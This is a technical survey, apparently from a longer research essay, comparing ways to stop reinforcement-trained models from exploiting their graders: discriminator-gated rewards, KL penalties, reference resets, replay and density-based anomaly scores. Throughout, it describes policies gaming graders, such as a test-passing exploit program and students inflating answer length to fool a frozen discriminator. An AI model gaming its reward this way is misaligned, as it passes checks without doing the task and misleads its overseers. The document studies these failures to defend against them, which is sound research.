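For stories, the discriminator compared short descriptions rather than the full text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote these descriptions, which covered each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full stories, it relied heavily on length. The policy changed the length of its stories in response, the discriminator adjusted, and length swung widely during training. The judge also scored these stories lower.

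Summaries solve this problem by hiding length, but they depend on the model that writes them. The same model also served as the judge during training, so a story that misled it could gain an advantage in both the summary and the judgment. GPT-5.5's separate judgments make it less likely that this advantage explains the whole gain in win rate.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a discriminator's reward depends directly on which of the policy's outputs are compared with the demonstrations. If the discriminator trains only on recent outputs, it can stop detecting an old exploit, and the policy can then return to it. Damani and colleagues draw half of the comparison outputs from recent ones and half from the whole training run. But including older outputs can also keep the score low for a correct method that the policy discovered. Suppose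 the method makes up 0.1% of demonstrations and 5% of the stored outputs. An ideal discriminator scores it at 0.001/0.051, or about 0.02, even if the policy has stopped using it.

### What happens to unusual correct answers

The four programs illustrate gating in the ideal case. Suppose that the demonstrations contain them in the same proportions as the reference policy and that the exploit (D) passes the tests. Under VARL, the common bug (B) earns no reward and disappears. The policy then settles where the three passing programs have equal discriminator scores, which happens when they keep their original proportions to one another. The ordinary correct program (A) ends at 99.6%, and the novel correct program (C) and the exploit end at 0.2% each. This is Dymetman's filtered model, in which C is still 500 times rarer than A. MARA's bonus for rare good answers would instead make C more common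 relative to A.

Gating does better than a KL penalty when the grader rewards the exploit, D, too highly. If D earns 2 instead of 1 before the multiplication, it rises to only 0.5% of the output, compared with 97.8% under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$. Even a reward of 100 would raise it to only about 25%, because its discriminator score falls as it becomes more common. But if the grader correctly gave C twice the reward of A, C would also rise to only 0.5% under gating.

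A larger problem arises when the policy has to choose a method before knowing whether it will work. Its expected reward is then the method's chance of passing times the discriminator's score. A familiar method that works 30% of the time and scores 0.5 earns 0.15 on average, while an unusual method that always works but scores 0.1 earns only 0.10. So although VARL ranks correct finished answers above incorrect ones, it can still train the policy to prefer a method that usually fails over one that always works.

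In Weihs and colleagues' door game, an extreme case, the learner does best by entering a code, which the expert never does. Suppose the verifier passes any game that ends with a gain. Entering the code always passes, but an ideal discriminator scores it 0. Guessing among the three free doors passes a third of the time, and a successful guess scores 1/2 because it looks just like the expert's choice. The gated reward therefore averages 1/6 for guessing and 0 for the code, so an agent trained on it would guess, as a pure imitator does. The mimicry objection still applies under gating whenever the learner's best method is one the demonstrator never uses.

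Damani and colleagues' experiments couldn't reveal much of this harm. In bug fixing, they treated small edits as a sign of quality, so replacing a clumsy program with a much better one would have counted as a fault. In the story task, they measured success partly by closeness to the human mix of styles. The arithmetic task has an objective true reward, and VARL nearly matched a model trained on that reward, so the discriminator apparently suppressed few correct answers. But it had little chance to do so, because correct formulas in that task look much alike and the discriminator was not shown how the model found them.

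A better test would use demonstrations that consistently follow an inferior method, and a verifier that measures how good a result is instead of only whether it passes. Go would qualify, since AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that people hadn't played. If VARL trained on human games did worse than training on wins alone, the difference would show how much resemblance to human play had hurt performance.

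### Replacing the verifier with a discriminator

In Damani and colleagues' tests, a model trained with the discriminator alone learned style but little about correctness. Other researchers have made a discriminator work without a verifier, usually by giving it another way to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

One way is to have the learner imitate a stronger model, since resembling a stronger model is a reasonable proxy for quality. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained smaller "student" models to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, using only the text of its answers. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student learns to raise its own score.

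GAD raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score on test conversations from 50.0 to 52.1, with GPT-4o as the judge. Fine-tuning the student directly on the teacher's answers gave 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7. The directly fine-tuned student shared more short phrases with the teacher than the GAD student did but scored lower, so copying the teacher's wording wasn't what helped most. Length may explain part of the gain, since GAD's answers averaged 439 tokens and the teacher's 329. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

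GAD also shows why the discriminator has to keep learning. When Ye and colleagues froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating it, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

A second way is to have the discriminator reason about the answers. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train one language model as both the policy and a critic. The critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or calls a tie. The policy gets a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and a smaller one for a tie. The first four rows of the table show accuracy, and the last shows the win rate against expert poems.

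| Task and model size | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | RARO (no verifier) | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching 24 from four numbers, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| General mathematics, 3B | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| General mathematics, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | not available |

The method, called RARO, comes close to a real verifier on the number game, where a critic can easily check the arithmetic. On general mathematics, where checking an answer may mean solving the problem, it falls 7 to 10 points short. The critic probably acts partly as a verifier in both cases, since disagreeing with the expert is strong evidence of a mistake when a question has one right answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.9% without the critic's reasoning,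 and to 36.9% without the side-by-side comparison.

Allowing ties lets the critic give some credit to a novel answer that is as good as the expert's. If it must always identify the expert's answer, it can use any difference between the two. Without ties, accuracy was 38.6%.

Cai and colleagues found that the policy could still exploit the critic by cycling through a fixed set of tricks. To counter this, they drew half of the critic's training examples from past answers. Without those past answers, accuracy dropped to 35.4%. The rewards still swung up and down during training on poetry.

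### When the labels teach style

The third way is to change what the discriminator learns to distinguish. The usual labels mark every expert answer as good and every policy answer as bad, even when the policy's answer is correct. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such labels teach a discriminator to recognize style instead of good reasoning.

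One approach relabels the examples by correctness. A policy's answer counts as good if its final result matches the expert's, and as bad otherwise. The approach also corrupts some expert solutions, for instance by changing a number or changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and labels these as bad. Both labels then include expert and policy writing, so style no longer reveals the label.

They tested the change on a 3-billion-parameter model solving school mathematics problems.

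| Labels | Accuracy of trained model | Reward's correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert good, policy bad | 31% | 0.18 |
| Agreement with the expert's result | 56% | 0.47 |
| Agreement, plus corrupted expert solutions | 56% to 58% | 0.54 |

With the full set of corruptions, the reward's correlation with formatting also fell to 0.11, from 0.28 with the original labels. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from using agreement. Comparing final results with an expert's is very close to using an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as needing no verifier. Their experiment is therefore good evidence for the view behind VARL, that resemblance is more useful once something else has checked correctness. Models they trained directly on correct final answers were more accurate than those trained with their learned reward in all nine combinations of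 model and dataset.

### Penalizing only suspicious rewards

VARL lets resemblance count when an answer passes. Training can also apply a KL penalty only where the grader seems unreliable. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train image generators.

Image graders are easy to exploit. A program that checks whether an image contains the requested words, for example, may give full marks to a noisy picture with a blurred background. GARDO looks for images that the grader in training likes much more than other graders do. Let $w(x)$ be the share of other images in a batch that image $x$ beats according to the training grader, and $w_1(x)$ and $w_2(x)$ the same for two independent reward models. The suspicion score is

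$$U(x)=w(x)-\frac{w_1(x)+w_2(x)}{2}.$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 40% on the other two has a score of 0.55, the difference between them. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest scores, about 10% of them. An unusual image that does well on all three rewards therefore avoids the penalty, an exception that could not be made using reference probability alone.

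The method has two other parts. A *reference reset* replaces the reference policy with the current one when the two drift too far apart or after enough training steps, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling the policy back to where it began. A diversity adjustment gives more weight to images that differ from others made for the same prompt, but only if their reward is above average. This is gating in reverse, since the quality that counts only in good images is difference rather than resemblance.

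The table shows results for a task that rewards images with the right objects in the right numbers and positions. He and colleagues also measured quality with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that they did not use in training.

| Training method | Task score | HPSv3 quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
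| GARDO without the diversity adjustment | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The selective penalty kept the full gain on the task and avoided much of the loss in quality, but GARDO's images still scored lower on HPSv3 than images from the original model or from the model trained with the ordinary penalty. Part of the improvement came from a simpler change, which was to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Damani and colleagues also do. He and colleagues found that this change alone reduced hacking somewhat.

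A selective penalty misses an exploit that all three graders score too highly, and after a reference reset the exploit becomes part of the behavior that the penalty protects. The penalty may also apply to a good image in an unfamiliar style if the two other graders, which were trained on human ratings, score the image too low.

Unlike VARL's experiments, one of GARDO's tests measures behavior that the original model almost never produces. He et al. trained a model to draw one to nine objects, then asked it for 10 or 11.

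| Training method | 1 to 9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| KL penalty on every image, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No KL penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The heavier ordinary penalty held back the new ability, while the lighter one barely affected it. GARDO did better than training with no penalty, so penalizing fewer images can't fully explain its result. The diversity adjustment is a likely cause, because in a small simulation it alone led a policy to find a high-reward region that the reference policy rarely visited.

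## Does the reference already contain the good behavior?

Staying close to a reference policy does little harm if the reference often produces good answers, but can limit how good the trained policy becomes if it rarely does. Much of the disagreement about resemblance therefore depends on how many times developers would have to sample the reference before seeing a good answer, which they can measure.

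### Counting draws

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this quantity *coverage*. For a policy $\pi$, let $\pi(Y^*_x\mid x)$ be its total probability of giving one of the highest-reward responses to prompt $x$. Coverage is then

$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

the expected number of draws needed to see a best response, averaged over prompts. Fewer draws mean better coverage.

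A correct answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes an average of 1,000 draws to appear, and has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000. Reinforcement learning usually draws far fewer responses per prompt. With 16, this answer appears in about one group in 63. If every response in the other groups is wrong, GRPO gets no training signal from them, because it compares responses only within a group.

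The hardest prompts dominate the average. If a model solves 99 problems half the time and the remaining problem once in 10,000 draws, its coverage is 102 draws, although a typical problem takes two.

Coverage can be good even when some good answers are rare. In the four-program example, the reference policy has a coverage of about two draws when the tests accept A, C and D, because A alone makes up half of its output. If only the novel program, C, were acceptable, coverage would be 1,000 draws.

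### Coverage collapse

Training can make a policy's coverage much worse than the reference policy's, even while average reward rises. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has 102 possible responses. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16. The second-best has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 1/3. The other 100 have a reward of 0 and share the remaining probability.

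The policy assigns each response a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. As in Sinha and colleagues' account of collapse, common responses get larger updates, because each step of gradient training changes a logit by the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. The average reward starts at 0.329, so with a learning rate of 1 the best response's logit rises by $0.0625\times0.671$, or 0.042. The runner-up's logit rises by $0.333\times0.471$, or 0.157, almost four times as much despite its lower reward. After this step, the average reward is up to 0.356, but the best response's probability is down from 6.25% to 6.16%.

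As the runner-up's probability approaches 1, the average reward approaches 0.8 and training slows. The best response still earns 0.2 more than the average, but its updates are proportional to its probability, which is shrinking. At a probability of 0.1%, its logit rises by only 0.0002 per step. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*. It happens even with exact gradients, so unlucky sampling isn't the cause.

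Their theorem concerns a similar problem in which the best response starts with a probability of 1/6, so coverage starts at six draws. The second-best response earns $1-3\varepsilon$ and starts with a probability of 1/3. Before the policy settles within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible reward, its coverage must worsen to somewhere between $\frac{1}{7}e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ and $3e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$ draws. That is between about 390 and 8,100 draws at $\varepsilon=0.001$, and more than 10 billion at $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

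These numbers look worse than they are, because the runner-up is nearly as good as the best response. When coverage exceeds 10 billion draws, the runner-up earns 0.9997. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem's lower limit is 1.7 draws, which is better than the starting coverage, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that coverage collapses. It proves that collapse can be extreme when closing a very small reward gap. The toy problem has a larger gap, so it is better evidence that collapse can matter at ordinary levels of accuracy.

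### Why a KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent it

A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. It discourages the policy from dropping responses that the base model gives, but a penalty weak enough to allow the required improvement is too weak to preserve coverage.

In the theorem's example, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward must give the best response at least two-thirds of the time. The base model gives the runner-up twice as often as the best response, so training must multiply the odds of the best response against the runner-up by at least four. By the ratio result, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies these odds by $e^{3\varepsilon/\beta}$, so $\beta$ can be at most $3\varepsilon/\log 4$, which is about 0.002 when $\varepsilon=0.001$.

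At that weight, the penalty does little to counter the collapse. It acts like a bonus of $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ for any response that has become rarer. When the best response has lost 99.9% of its original probability, the bonus is only about 0.015. By comparison, the reward differences are close to 1 early in training, when the policy is mainly learning to avoid responses that earn nothing.

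### Moving the reference

Resetting the reference, which GARDO also does, can avoid this problem. Each round of training starts from a new reference and only has to move the model a short distance from it, so the penalty can be much heavier without stopping overall progress.

If training reaches the exact optimum in each round, it multiplies every response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The best response gets the largest multiplier, so its probability never falls. Coverage collapse comes from the path that gradient training takes toward a distant optimum, and a heavy penalty keeps the optimum nearby.

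In the toy problem with a fixed reference, Huang and colleagues used a weight of $\beta=0.04$, which was about the heaviest that still allowed an average reward of 0.99. With resets they used $\beta=1.28$, about 30 times as heavy. Without resets, that weight would have limited the average reward to 0.47.

| Training method | Steps to reach an average reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference, β = 0.04 | 7,364 |
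| Reset every 100 steps, β = 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps, β = 1.28 | 520 |

Huang and colleagues also prove that if training solves each round accurately enough, every policy produced during training gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did, for most prompts. They show that versions of several standard algorithms meet this condition, but only for a simplified model that adjusts weights on fixed features.

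Resets preserve coverage but don't create it. The number of samples in these guarantees grows at least in inverse proportion to the probability the base model assigns to an answer, so learning an answer with a probability of one in a million requires at least a thousand times as many samples as learning one with a probability of one in a thousand.

### What resets give up

Each reset also weakens the penalty as a safeguard. Ackermann and colleagues show that $k$ fully solved rounds at weight $\beta$ lead to the same optimal policy as a single round at $\beta/k$. The table applies this result to the four programs with the faulty grader, which gives the exploit a reward of 2.

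| Rounds at β = 0.5 | Equivalent β, no resets | A, ordinary correct | B, ordinary wrong | C, novel correct | D, exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 86.8% | 11.7% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 88.5% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 55.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 44.5% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 97.8% |

The second round helps slightly because it removes most of the common bug, but the exploit dominates after that. Always writing D has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the original reference but only 2.3 nats from the second-round policy, which already writes D in nearly a tenth of its responses. The penalty is therefore about a third as large when the second-round policy is the reference.

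The same process could also promote a rare response that is good. If a good grader gave C a reward of 2 for being the better program and gave D a reward of 1, C and D would trade places in the table. Resets favor whichever rare response earns the most reward, whether or not it is good. If A and C earn the same reward, resets don't change their odds of 500 to 1.

### Resets in practice

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with a learned reward model, where exploitation is a real risk. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, with a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the true reward, and following instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The table shows win rates against reference answers.

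| Task and model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets gave large gains for three of the four summarization models but no consistent gain on instructions. On the summaries, resets did better than expected from the formula for the optimal policy. Ackermann and colleagues compared a run at $\beta=0.3$ with resets to a run at $\beta=0.06$ without them. Once the two runs had roughly the same theoretical optimum, their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a clearly higher true reward. Gradually lowering $\beta$ while keeping the original reference also helped, but less.

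Their explanation is that long rounds have the same effect as gradient regularization, moving the policy into flatter regions of the proxy reward. So resets can improve the true reward even though, in theory, they weaken the penalty. But these runs covered only about half a dozen rounds, and each further round lowers the equivalent $\beta$.

ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged reinforcement learning, is an earlier and better-known use of resets. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers reported that a penalty toward a fixed reference could come to dominate the training loss and slow the policy's updates, so they reset the reference when reward stopped improving. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarization tests, a lighter penalty didn't work as well as resets, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty.

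### Replaying past successes

Another way to preserve coverage is *replay*, which saves the correct answers a model produces during training and keeps training the model on them. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) compares replay with a KL penalty.

They first show that models forget a great deal even when the set of training problems never changes. An 8-billion-parameter model raised its average accuracy on competition mathematics from 23.7% to 34.4%. Counting its best performance on each problem at any point in training, the model gained 28.2 points, but it had lost 17.5 of them by the end.

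Some of the forgetting comes from the order in which a changing policy produces its training data. Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them to fine-tune fresh copies of the original model. In all six combinations of model and task, copies that saw the answers in their original order forgot more than copies that saw them shuffled.

Replay adds a small term to the training objective that raises the probability of stored correct answers, favoring problems the model has recently done poorly on. The table shows the chance of solving a problem in one attempt (*pass@1*) and in at least one of 64 attempts (*pass@64*). The standard runs had no KL penalty.

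| Task and model | Base model | Standard training | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5%, 76.4% | 93.4%, 98.0% | 96.6%, 100% |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.4%, 22.4% | 31.8%, 31.8% | 58.6%, 59.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B | 15.5%, 63.6% | 23.1%, 54.0% | 25.5%, 62.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.3%, 60.2% | 19.7%, 42.7% | 19.9%, 57.8% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 23.7%, 77.3% | 34.4%, 68.8% | 41.3%, 75.5% |
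| Coding, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.2%, 84.8% | 63.0%, 70.3% | 65.2%, 83.7% |
| Coding, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.4%, 85.8% | 66.7%, 80.0% | 67.0%, 83.5% |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 23.8%, 80.8% | 60.5%, 69.8% | 59.6%, 77.9% |

The letter arithmetic result looks much like coverage collapse. In these puzzles, each letter in an addition problem stands for a digit. The model trained without replay solved 31.8% of the puzzles whether it had one attempt or 64. It had largely stopped improving within 150 steps, because it no longer produced correct answers to the puzzles it was failing. Replay kept those answers available and nearly doubled the final accuracy.

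Shen and colleagues tested KL penalties with weights of 0.001 and 0.01 on mathematics and coding. On mathematics, both penalties limited what the model learned, and the model still forgot more than it did with replay. On coding, the base model could already solve about 85% of problems within 64 attempts. The 0.01 penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply limited learning. At higher learning rates on mathematics, training without a penalty broke down. Adding a KL penalty didn't reliably prevent this, but training with replay remained stable.

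The difference comes from what each method protects. A KL penalty toward the base model pulls the whole distribution back toward that model, including its wrong answers, and doesn't specifically protect abilities gained during training. Replay protects only answers that earned a reward, no matter when the model found them. Replay is therefore a poor safeguard against a faulty grader, because it would store and rehearse an exploit as readily as a real solution.

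### Can training go beyond the base model?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, the reference policy limits what training can achieve, with or without a penalty. Yue and colleagues argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but not when each had many.

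*SAGE* restates a theorem by Wu and colleagues (2025) that supports the same view. According to the theorem, any correct answer whose probability under the trained policy is above some small threshold was already above that threshold under the reference. The threshold has to be so low that training would never sample an answer below it. Otherwise the four programs would be a counterexample, since training under a KL penalty doubles C's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, which would cross a threshold of 0.15%. The underlying idea is that training can't directly reward an answer it never samples.

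Training can still make such an answer more likely indirectly, because a neural network uses the same parameters for many prompts. GARDO's image generator trained only on requests for one to nine objects, yet it became much better at drawing ten. Training can also make a rare solution common by making the model better at each step. If a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it completes the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on other problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds about 35% of the time. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that models do learn new skills this way, by composing old ones.

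Shen and colleagues' table contains evidence for both sides. On mathematics and coding, standard training lowered pass@64 for all six models, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Replay recovered most of the loss but never raised the score above the base model's. On the two kinds of puzzle, training raised pass@64 substantially.

The puzzle scores are hard to interpret because a model can guess. In Knights and Knaves, the solver decides which of three to seven people always tell the truth and which always lie. Flipping a coin for each person would solve 4.8% of these puzzles in one attempt and 78% in 64 attempts. The base model scored 6.5% and 76.4%, which gives little evidence that it could reason through the harder puzzles. The trained model solved 93.4% on the first attempt, so it had learned something that pass@64 couldn't detect, even though the base model could already produce the correct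 final answers.

The apparent expansion in letter arithmetic may also depend on stopping at 64 attempts. The base model scored about as well as it would if each attempt had a 0.4% chance of solving any given puzzle. At that rate, it would solve 98% of the puzzles with 1,000 attempts at each, far more than either trained model solved.

The mathematics and coding results are the better evidence for a ceiling, because lucky guesses are less likely there. But they come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they show only that these training runs didn't expand coverage at 64 attempts. The success of replay also suggests that forgetting caused much of the decline, rather than a limit set by the base model.

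### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers have responded to these drawbacks by dropping the penalty. Yu and colleagues left it out of DAPO, their 2025 open-source system for training reasoning models, and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 later did the same. Ackermann and colleagues' tests showed that dropping the penalty is much safer with an answer key than with an AI judge.

Dropping the penalty doesn't solve the coverage problem. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, the lower bound on training time is much higher without it. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ and the highest learning rate allowed, the bound is about 680 steps with a penalty and more than $10^{25}$ without one. Shen and colleagues used no penalty in the runs where their models lost so much of their pass@64.

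Ackermann and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics without a penalty. On the hardest group of questions, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest group, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and kept improving slightly.

Some methods without an explicit penalty still stay close to a reference. Training for the Kimi models matches the log ratio between the new policy and the most recent one to the reward. Huang and colleagues show that this has a similar effect to a KL penalty with resets. DeepSeek's training procedures combine an explicit penalty with periodic resets. A recent reference keeps each update small enough to keep training stable, but it doesn't hold the policy near the behavior that designers originally trusted.

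### Measuring coverage for a given task

Developers can test how much this matters for a particular task by sampling the reference policy heavily before training. If it fails a problem 3,000 times in a row, they can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1 in 1,000. After training, they can give the trained policy the same problems and number of attempts. If it solves only problems that the reference policy already solved fairly often, little has probably been lost by staying close to the reference. If it reliably solves problems that the reference policy failed thousands of times, training went further, and developers could repeat the run with a KL penalty to see whether those gains survive.

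For puzzles with few possible answers, the comparison should include a guessing baseline or a check of the reasoning as well as the answer. When some methods are better than others, developers should also count each method separately. Otherwise the four-program reference policy would appear to have excellent coverage because of A, even though it writes C only once in 1,000 attempts.

The check also has to be stricter than the reward used in training. The faulty grader gives its highest score to the exploit, D, so a coverage of 1,000 draws under that grader would measure how hard it is to find D. An algorithm that preserved this coverage would preserve access to the exploit.

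## Density-based anomaly scores and the choice of description

Developers who want to score how closely a new behavior resembles a reference policy's behavior have to decide what to compare, whereas counting how often the policy solves a problem only requires them to recognize a solution. They might describe a program by its text, its running time or the files it changes, and a program can be ordinary in one respect and strange in another. For example, Damani and colleagues' discriminator relied on length when given full stories but couldn't when given summaries. The choice of description matters even more for the anomaly score $-\log p(y)$, which can change when only the units of measurement change.

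### The most probable outcome can be very unusual

An anomaly detector that flags anything below a chosen density treats the most probable outcome as the most normal one.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5\times10^{-23}$. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less probable. But there are about $1.4\times10^{28}$ such sequences, so exactly 60 heads comes up about 8% of the time, while 100 heads almost never does.

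The *typical set* captures what usually happens. It contains the outcomes whose anomaly score is close to the average score, which is the distribution's entropy $H$:

$$\bigl|-\log p(y)-H\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

For the coin, $H$ is 67.3 nats. About 97% of the time, the sequence has 50 to 70 heads and scores within about 4 nats of $H$. The sequence of 100 heads scores 51.1, which is far too low to be typical, but a policy trained to minimize its anomaly score would learn to produce it every time.

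### Using a density as a reward

A density can still work as a reward if something offsets this pull toward the most probable outcome. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, did this with a method called FORM, which trains simulated robots to imitate an expert. One model, $p^D$, learns to predict the expert's next observation $x_t$ from the previous one. A second model, $p^I$, learns to predict the imitator's observations in the same way and keeps learning as the imitator changes. The reward at each step is

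$$r_t=\log p^D(x_t\mid x_{t-1})-\log p^I(x_t\mid x_{t-1}).$$

With accurate models, the imitator's average total reward is minus its KL divergence from the expert, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the two behave identically. If the expert were the coin, an imitator that always produced heads would receive $\log 0.6-\log 1$, or −0.51, per toss, while one that produced heads 60% of the time would average zero.

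On 13 control tasks, FORM performed about as well as carefully regularized versions of GAIL that also learned without seeing the expert's actions. When a simulated humanoid had to run, for example, the expert scored 737, FORM 691 and the regularized versions of GAIL 677 to 692.

Jaegle and colleagues then changed the description by adding 8 or 16 irrelevant binary features to each observation, which stayed fixed during an episode. The demonstrations contained only a limited set of patterns of these features, while the imitator could encounter any pattern. FORM still worked with as few as 10 demonstrated patterns. With 8 extra features and 10 patterns, a regularized version of GAIL largely failed at a running task.

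GAIL's discriminator compares how often observations occur, so it can identify the robot by an unfamiliar pattern, however well the robot runs. FORM's reward depends instead on how one observation leads to the next, which a fixed pattern has little effect on.

### Image models that ranked the wrong images as normal

Density models have also failed as detectors in practice. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained several kinds of image model on photos of things like dogs, trucks and horses. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photos of house numbers than to the kind of photos they were trained on, so a detector that flags low likelihoods would have missed the house numbers. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the new images are simpler than the training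 images.

Samples from these models never look like house numbers, so the problem resembles the 100 heads. In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing for membership in the typical set instead:

1. Estimate the entropy by averaging $-\log p$ over the training images.
2. Average $-\log p$ over a batch of new images.
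3. Flag the batch if the two averages differ by more than they do for 99% of batches drawn from normal images held out of training.

The table shows how often the test flagged batches of unfamiliar images. Glow and PixelCNN are two kinds of image model.

| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | house numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
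| Glow, clothing | handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, varied photos (ImageNet) | objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of normal batches in these cases. It works well when the likelihoods differ and the batch is large enough. In the last row, the letters had almost the same range of likelihoods as the clothing, so the test couldn't tell them apart.

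The same weakness appears with coin tosses. A run of 60 heads followed by 40 tails has exactly the average score and passes the test, although most people would find it suspicious. Small batches also limit the test's use in training, where a penalty usually has to score one response at a time.

### The same outcomes under different descriptions

It would be natural to blame these failures on inaccurate density models. Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh explain in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* why even a perfect model can fail. A density is an amount of probability per unit of measurement, so stretching part of the scale lowers the density there. If an invertible function $f$ relabels each outcome $x$ as $z=f(x)$, the new density is

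$$p_Z(z)=\frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Suppose that correct programs for some task take between 1 and 10 seconds to run, and that the running time $t$ has density $1/(t\ln 10)$. If we record speed instead, as $v=f(t)=1/t$ runs per second, then $|f'(t)|=1/t^2$, so the density of the speed is $t^2/(t\ln 10)$, or $t/\ln 10$. As programs get slower, the density of the time falls while the density of the speed rises.

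| Description | Density of a 1-second program | Density of a 10-second program | Programs flagged by a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 0.43 | 0.04 | slower than 8.9 seconds |
| Speed in runs per second | 0.43 | 4.34 | faster than 1.12 seconds |
| Logarithm (base 10) of time | 1 | 1 | none stand out |

All three rows describe the same programs with perfect accuracy. A penalty based on time would discourage the slowest programs, while one based on speed would discourage the fastest, which might use a better algorithm that few programmers know. The typical set doesn't help with the third description, because every program has exactly the average score.

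Relabeling outcomes can make their densities match any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. If the relabeling $f$ has slope $f'(x)=p_X(x)/s(x)$, the new density at $f(x)$ is $p_X(x)/f'(x)=s(x)$. Le Lan and Dinh prove this for any number of dimensions. A density ranking therefore doesn't establish which outcomes are anomalous unless there is some reason to prefer one description.

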